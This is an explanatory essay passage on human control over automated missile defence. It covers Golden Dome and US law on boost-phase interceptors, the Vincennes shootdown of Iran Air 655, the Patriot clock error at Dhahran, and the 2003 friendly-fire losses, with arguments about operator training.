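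Those interceptors would clearly fall under section 224, which refers to strategic defence in general and mentions SDI only in its heading, but much of the rest of Golden Dome would not. The House Armed Services Committee's *Strengthening Strategic Deterrence, Missile Defense, & National Defense Space Capabilities*, a summary of the December 2025 act, describes a defence against hypersonic, ballistic and cruise missiles. A cruise missile has no boost phase in the sense the law intends, and a ballistic warhead nearing its target is past both of the phases the law covers. The policy of keeping a human in the loop for nuclear weapons does not cover these defences either, because it concerns the President's decision to use such weapons, and an interceptor that destroys its target by collision is not a nuclear weapon.

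Congress has been more specific about who should build the defence than about who should order it to fire. In December 2024 it required the Defense Secretary to name a senior official for a national air and missile defence. The U.S. Code lists that official's duties as designing the system, overseeing what the Pentagon buys, checking budgets and choosing sites, but does not include release authority. According to the committee's summary, the 2025 act requires the Pentagon to submit a plan for achieving the goals of the executive order. If the plan includes boost-phase weapons, somebody will have to decide what level of authority is appropriate for firing them.

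Who gives the order to fire matters more than it did a few years ago, because the range of possible targets has grown. Under the policy that Congress restated in 2024, the United States relied on nuclear deterrence against large and sophisticated attacks by near-peer countries, in practice Russia and China. The 2025 act changed that policy to match Golden Dome, and the executive order says the defence should also meet attacks by such countries. A boost-phase weapon meant to stop their missiles has to monitor their launch sites constantly, including when they are firing rockets for other purposes.

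### Could a machine be trusted with a defensive shot?

One argument for automatic fire is that an interceptor destroys a missile, not a city. A pebble with its own sensors, like Safeguard with its own radars, would have detected no targets during the computer fault of June 1980. Delay can also be very dangerous, because a large missile that survives the boost phase may release ten warheads.

This argument works well against false warnings caused by a broken computer, but much less well when a real launch is mistaken for an attack. During the Soviet training launch of March 1980, one missile seemed at first to be heading for the United States. An armed boost-phase defence programmed to stop missiles heading for America would probably have shot it down.

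Soviet leaders would then have had to work out why American weapons had destroyed a Soviet missile on a training flight. They might have accepted that it was a mistake, or reasoned that a country planning to strike first would switch on its missile defence beforehand to stop any Soviet missiles that survived the strike. A mistaken shot at a satellite would have raised similar fears. Congress was wary even of deliberate shots in space. The 1987 act barred the Air Force from testing its anti-satellite missile against an object in orbit until October 1988, unless the Soviet Union tested such a weapon first.

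With 30 seconds to decide, an officer would probably not have done much better than the computer that day. He would have seen the same track, apparently heading for the United States, and had a rule to follow in response. His approval would have satisfied section 224, and the missile would still have been destroyed. Advance notice of the exercise might have prevented this, but a computer can also check a list of announced launches.

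The earlier decision, about whether to arm the defence at all, would have helped. Nothing in March 1980 gave a President reason to arm it, and a locked defence would have let the training missile fall harmlessly. It would also have let through a real missile fired by accident, but that risk is worth taking in peacetime, because countries routinely test missiles and launch satellites, while nobody is known to have fired a nuclear missile at another country by mistake. Once a large attack has begun, the case for letting the computers fire is strong, since one more wrong shot could hardly start a war that is already under way.

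## Did human override work in Aegis and Patriot?

The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot also had automatic modes and, unlike SDI weapons, were used in combat. Official inquiries into three disasters record what the crews knew, what they could have stopped and how long they had to act.

### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. The engineers of the earlier Naval Tactical Data System had promised captains that it would never fire by itself, but Aegis could do so if the captain allowed it. The crew controls much of its behaviour through doctrine statements, rules entered beforehand for how the computer should treat any track that meets certain conditions. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists the rules in force on the cruiser *Vincennes* on 3 July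 1988. They included these (distances at sea are in nautical miles):

- **Interrogation:** ask aircraft and ships more than 5 miles away for their identification codes once a minute.
- **Identification:** label an unknown aircraft "assumed enemy" if it is above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots.
- **Alert:** warn an operator about an approaching aircraft at 45 to 55 miles, and again at 15 to 30 miles.

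These rules only sorted tracks and drew attention to them. In its most automatic setting, Aegis could also fire missiles at tracks that matched the crew's rules unless somebody stopped it. In the other settings, people had to carry out some of the steps.

The *Vincennes* had a human in the loop for its long-range missiles. Only Captain Will Rogers and his tactical action officer could authorize a launch. Officers and operators had to select a weapon and assign a radar to guide it, and the captain had to turn a firing key. The ship also had two rapid-fire guns for stopping missiles at close range. One was broken, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, so it could not shoot until the crew removed the hold.

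### The airliner that seemed to dive

The *Vincennes* had been fighting Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner flew towards the ship, and the crew first labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile". Standing guidance in the region treated every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. The American regional command later ordered that guidance changed.

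About three minutes into the flight, an operator reported an identification code that American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He had placed a marker on the airliner at take-off and left it on for almost 90 seconds. The marker moved with the aircraft, but the equipment stayed set to receive replies from the airfield. Investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground had probably sent the code he reported. Aegis's automatic interrogation received only the code that air traffic controllers had given the airliner.

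The crew then made a second mistake, about altitude. The ship's computer tapes let investigators compare the radar data with what crew members remembered:

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the Aegis data | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, the highest it reached |
| 15 miles | About 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 12 miles | 12,370 feet | Hearing that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
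| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Some of these memories may come from after the missiles hit. One supervisor correctly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles, but by then the wreckage was falling into the sea. However, several people heard a petty officer report a descent before the captain fired. The investigators thought he might have confused the shrinking distance with altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was convinced an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously made the data fit.

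The correct altitude appeared on small displays at the operators' consoles, including one directly in front of the officer advising Rogers on the air threat. The four large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. Rogers was also following the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment onto the floor.

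He had permission to shoot at 20 miles but decided to wait. When an officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, he raised a hand to show he had heard. He turned the key when the aircraft was about ten miles away, roughly three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet while it was still climbing inside its assigned air corridor, killing all 290 people aboard.

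The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. The officers who reviewed their report disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General Crist, the regional commander, thought that the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this unlikely, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe's first public account, before the review, had repeated the crew's mistakes. His argument about altitude is still reasonable, but it doesn't explain why nobody corrected the identification.

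Men on the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, had better information. One took the aircraft for an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims. He recalled that this was reported to the frigate's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another man saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat to his own ship. Rogers's superior had approved the engagement, provided that the *Vincennes* warned the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link and could not check what the ship's crew told him, so his approval brought a second person into the decision but no new evidence.

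This does not mean that the computer should have made the decision. Aegis measured the airliner's path correctly but could not identify its type. The rule for high, fast aircraft would not have applied to an airliner at 12,000 feet and 380 knots. But if the crew had written a rule to fire at any approaching aircraft from Iran that ignored warnings, the computer would have fired at the airliner.

The inquiry recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and a listening window that would follow the marked aircraft. It also recommended including simulated airliners in exercises, so that crews would practise holding fire as well as shooting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon planned psychological tests for Aegis operators and did not discipline anyone.

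*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the way the armed forces buy and develop software contributes to accidents, and uses the *Vincennes* as one of its cases. The altitude display supports that argument. The ship's computers had the number Rogers needed, but years earlier the designers had left it off the screens he used.

### What a Patriot crew can control

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and about eight launchers. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. A crew member therefore sees that the computer has classified something as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, but has to ask for more detail to check the classification.

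*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic firing mode, which keeps a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, which leaves only human override. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, calls the automatic mode mostly "all-or-none" because it gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement short of halting it.

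One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that Patriot's rules for automatic firing came from Safeguard, the missile defence in North Dakota. Safeguard was meant to operate at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when few friendly aircraft would have been in the way. Patriot worked lower down, in airspace it might share with hundreds of friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to defend against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which came too fast for people to direct each step of an interception.

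### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and injured 98, according to Saǧlam's *Deadly Round-Off Error*. A Patriot battery was protecting the nearby air base but did not fire.

The cause was a small error in how the computer converted time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011..., which never ends, just as one third never ends in decimals. The computer could store only 24 binary digits in a register, so it cut off the rest. This made each tenth of a second too short by about 0.000000095 seconds.

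The clock lost about 0.0034 seconds an hour. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, so its calculated time was 0.3433 seconds behind.

That mattered because of the way Patriot tracked a missile. After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer used its speed and the time of detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed echoes only from that area, called the range gate. If the computer had the time wrong, it would look in the wrong place. The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) calculated how far the range gate would move:

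| Hours running | Error in seconds | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 metres |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours, the Scud would be outside the range gate. The 687-metre shift is based on a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At 3,750 miles an hour, the Scud speed the auditors give elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much to keep the missile inside the gate.

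Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so a slow clock need not have caused a miss. If both times are slow by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres. But Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains that programmers had introduced a more accurate time conversion without using it everywhere it was needed. This partial correction made the old flaw dangerous, because the program now subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one and the errors no longer cancelled.

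The crew's power to override the system was of little use here, because the system fired no shot for them to stop. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), an online summary of a magazine article, reports that the Scud never appeared on the crew's display. This is weak evidence, since the article attributed the failure to the missile's speed rather than the clock, but the range-gate error would be expected to keep the target off the display.

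Crews could have prevented the failure by restarting the system before the attack, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had learned from Israeli data that the range gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of operation. Army officials assumed that American crews did not run their batteries that long, because Patriot was designed to move often and operate for only a few hours at each site. They released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

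The Israelis had found the problem because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had refused to use recorders, fearing they might shut the system down. Afterwards the Army ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appeared only after long operation.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports a third incident, in which an American fighter bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it.

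The system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot crews were not supposed to attack aircraft, but they could defend themselves against such missiles. Because of the error, the rules allowed the crew to fire.

Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made the launchers ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

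Standby had prevented a launch, but the order that released it was the same one an officer would give to prepare for a possible attack. After that order, the only way to stop the engagement was to abort the missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board already knew the target was false. He doubted that the launch crew even knew they had hit an aircraft.

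A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found wider causes. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Links to other radars were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone". Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, so even a very small chance of mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile was likely to produce an accident somewhere among the 60 or so batteries.

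Training made it harder for crews to catch such mistakes. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic "have atrophied". The task force added that operators had learned to trust the software.

### Why supervision is a skilled job

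Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18 percent, had hit friendly aircraft. This led the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre to ask the U.S. Army Research Laboratory to study human performance. According to Hawley, who worked on the study, the general wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley did not think the Army could solve the problem by telling operators to pay attention. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then noticing its one mistake. When they do notice, they need time to work out what is happening before they can act. Supervisors also lose practice at judging for themselves, as one builder of expert systems had warned in the 1980s.

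Hawley argued that automation can require more training, because the operator must understand both the air battle and how the computer might misread it. After 1991 the Army instead cut crews' training and filled posts with less experienced people. Much of the remaining training consisted of set drills, which a soldier could pass by carrying out each step correctly, without ever facing a case in which the computer was wrong. Hawley called Patriot with an inadequately trained crew a "de facto fully automated system", whatever the official rules on human control.

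Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he had some reason to see the accidents as proving him right. But the task force and the Army's own briefing also found fault with the crews' training, and the false missile track supports him too. An officer could reject the track only if he knew that interference could create one, had another source to check it against and had time to do so.

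The task force wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's main actions. Hawley's account suggests that this would help only if the Army also changed how it trained and assigned crews. An extra approval button would have done little to protect the Tornado if the operator saw the same wrong label and had learned to trust it.

### The case for automatic fire

Hawley would keep Patriot's automatic mode. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, a crew that insists on checking each one may be overwhelmed. Distrusting a reliable system can also lead to deaths.

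The 2003 war gives some support to this view. The task force judged eight of the nine engagements of enemy missiles successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. A largely automatic defence could therefore protect the people under it even while it endangered friendly aircraft. However, the missiles were relatively slow and arrived in small numbers, so the results do not show how Patriot would handle a mass attack.

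After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force allowed Patriot to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. That protected aircraft, but Hawley thinks it effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, so nobody learned what harm the rule would have done. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

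The Navy had sent the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* to the Gulf partly because of Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which could reach a ship within seconds of launch. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the American frigate *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. Captains had good reason to fear waiting too long. But the airliner was much slower than a Scud and took more than seven minutes to come within dangerous range. That was enough time for somebody to read its altitude from a console, but not for a busy captain to do everything himself.

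One possible compromise is to allow automatic fire only against ballistic missiles and require human approval for firing on aircraft. The approval requirement would not have applied in the 2003 losses, because the computer did not classify either target as an aircraft. The check has to come earlier, when the system classifies the target, and it has to use evidence other than the label on the screen.

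The Army has made some changes along these lines, increasing oversight of firing decisions, including cases like those of 2003 in training, and teaching operators how to question the system's classifications. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had fully mastered this one. Hawley reports that in tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.
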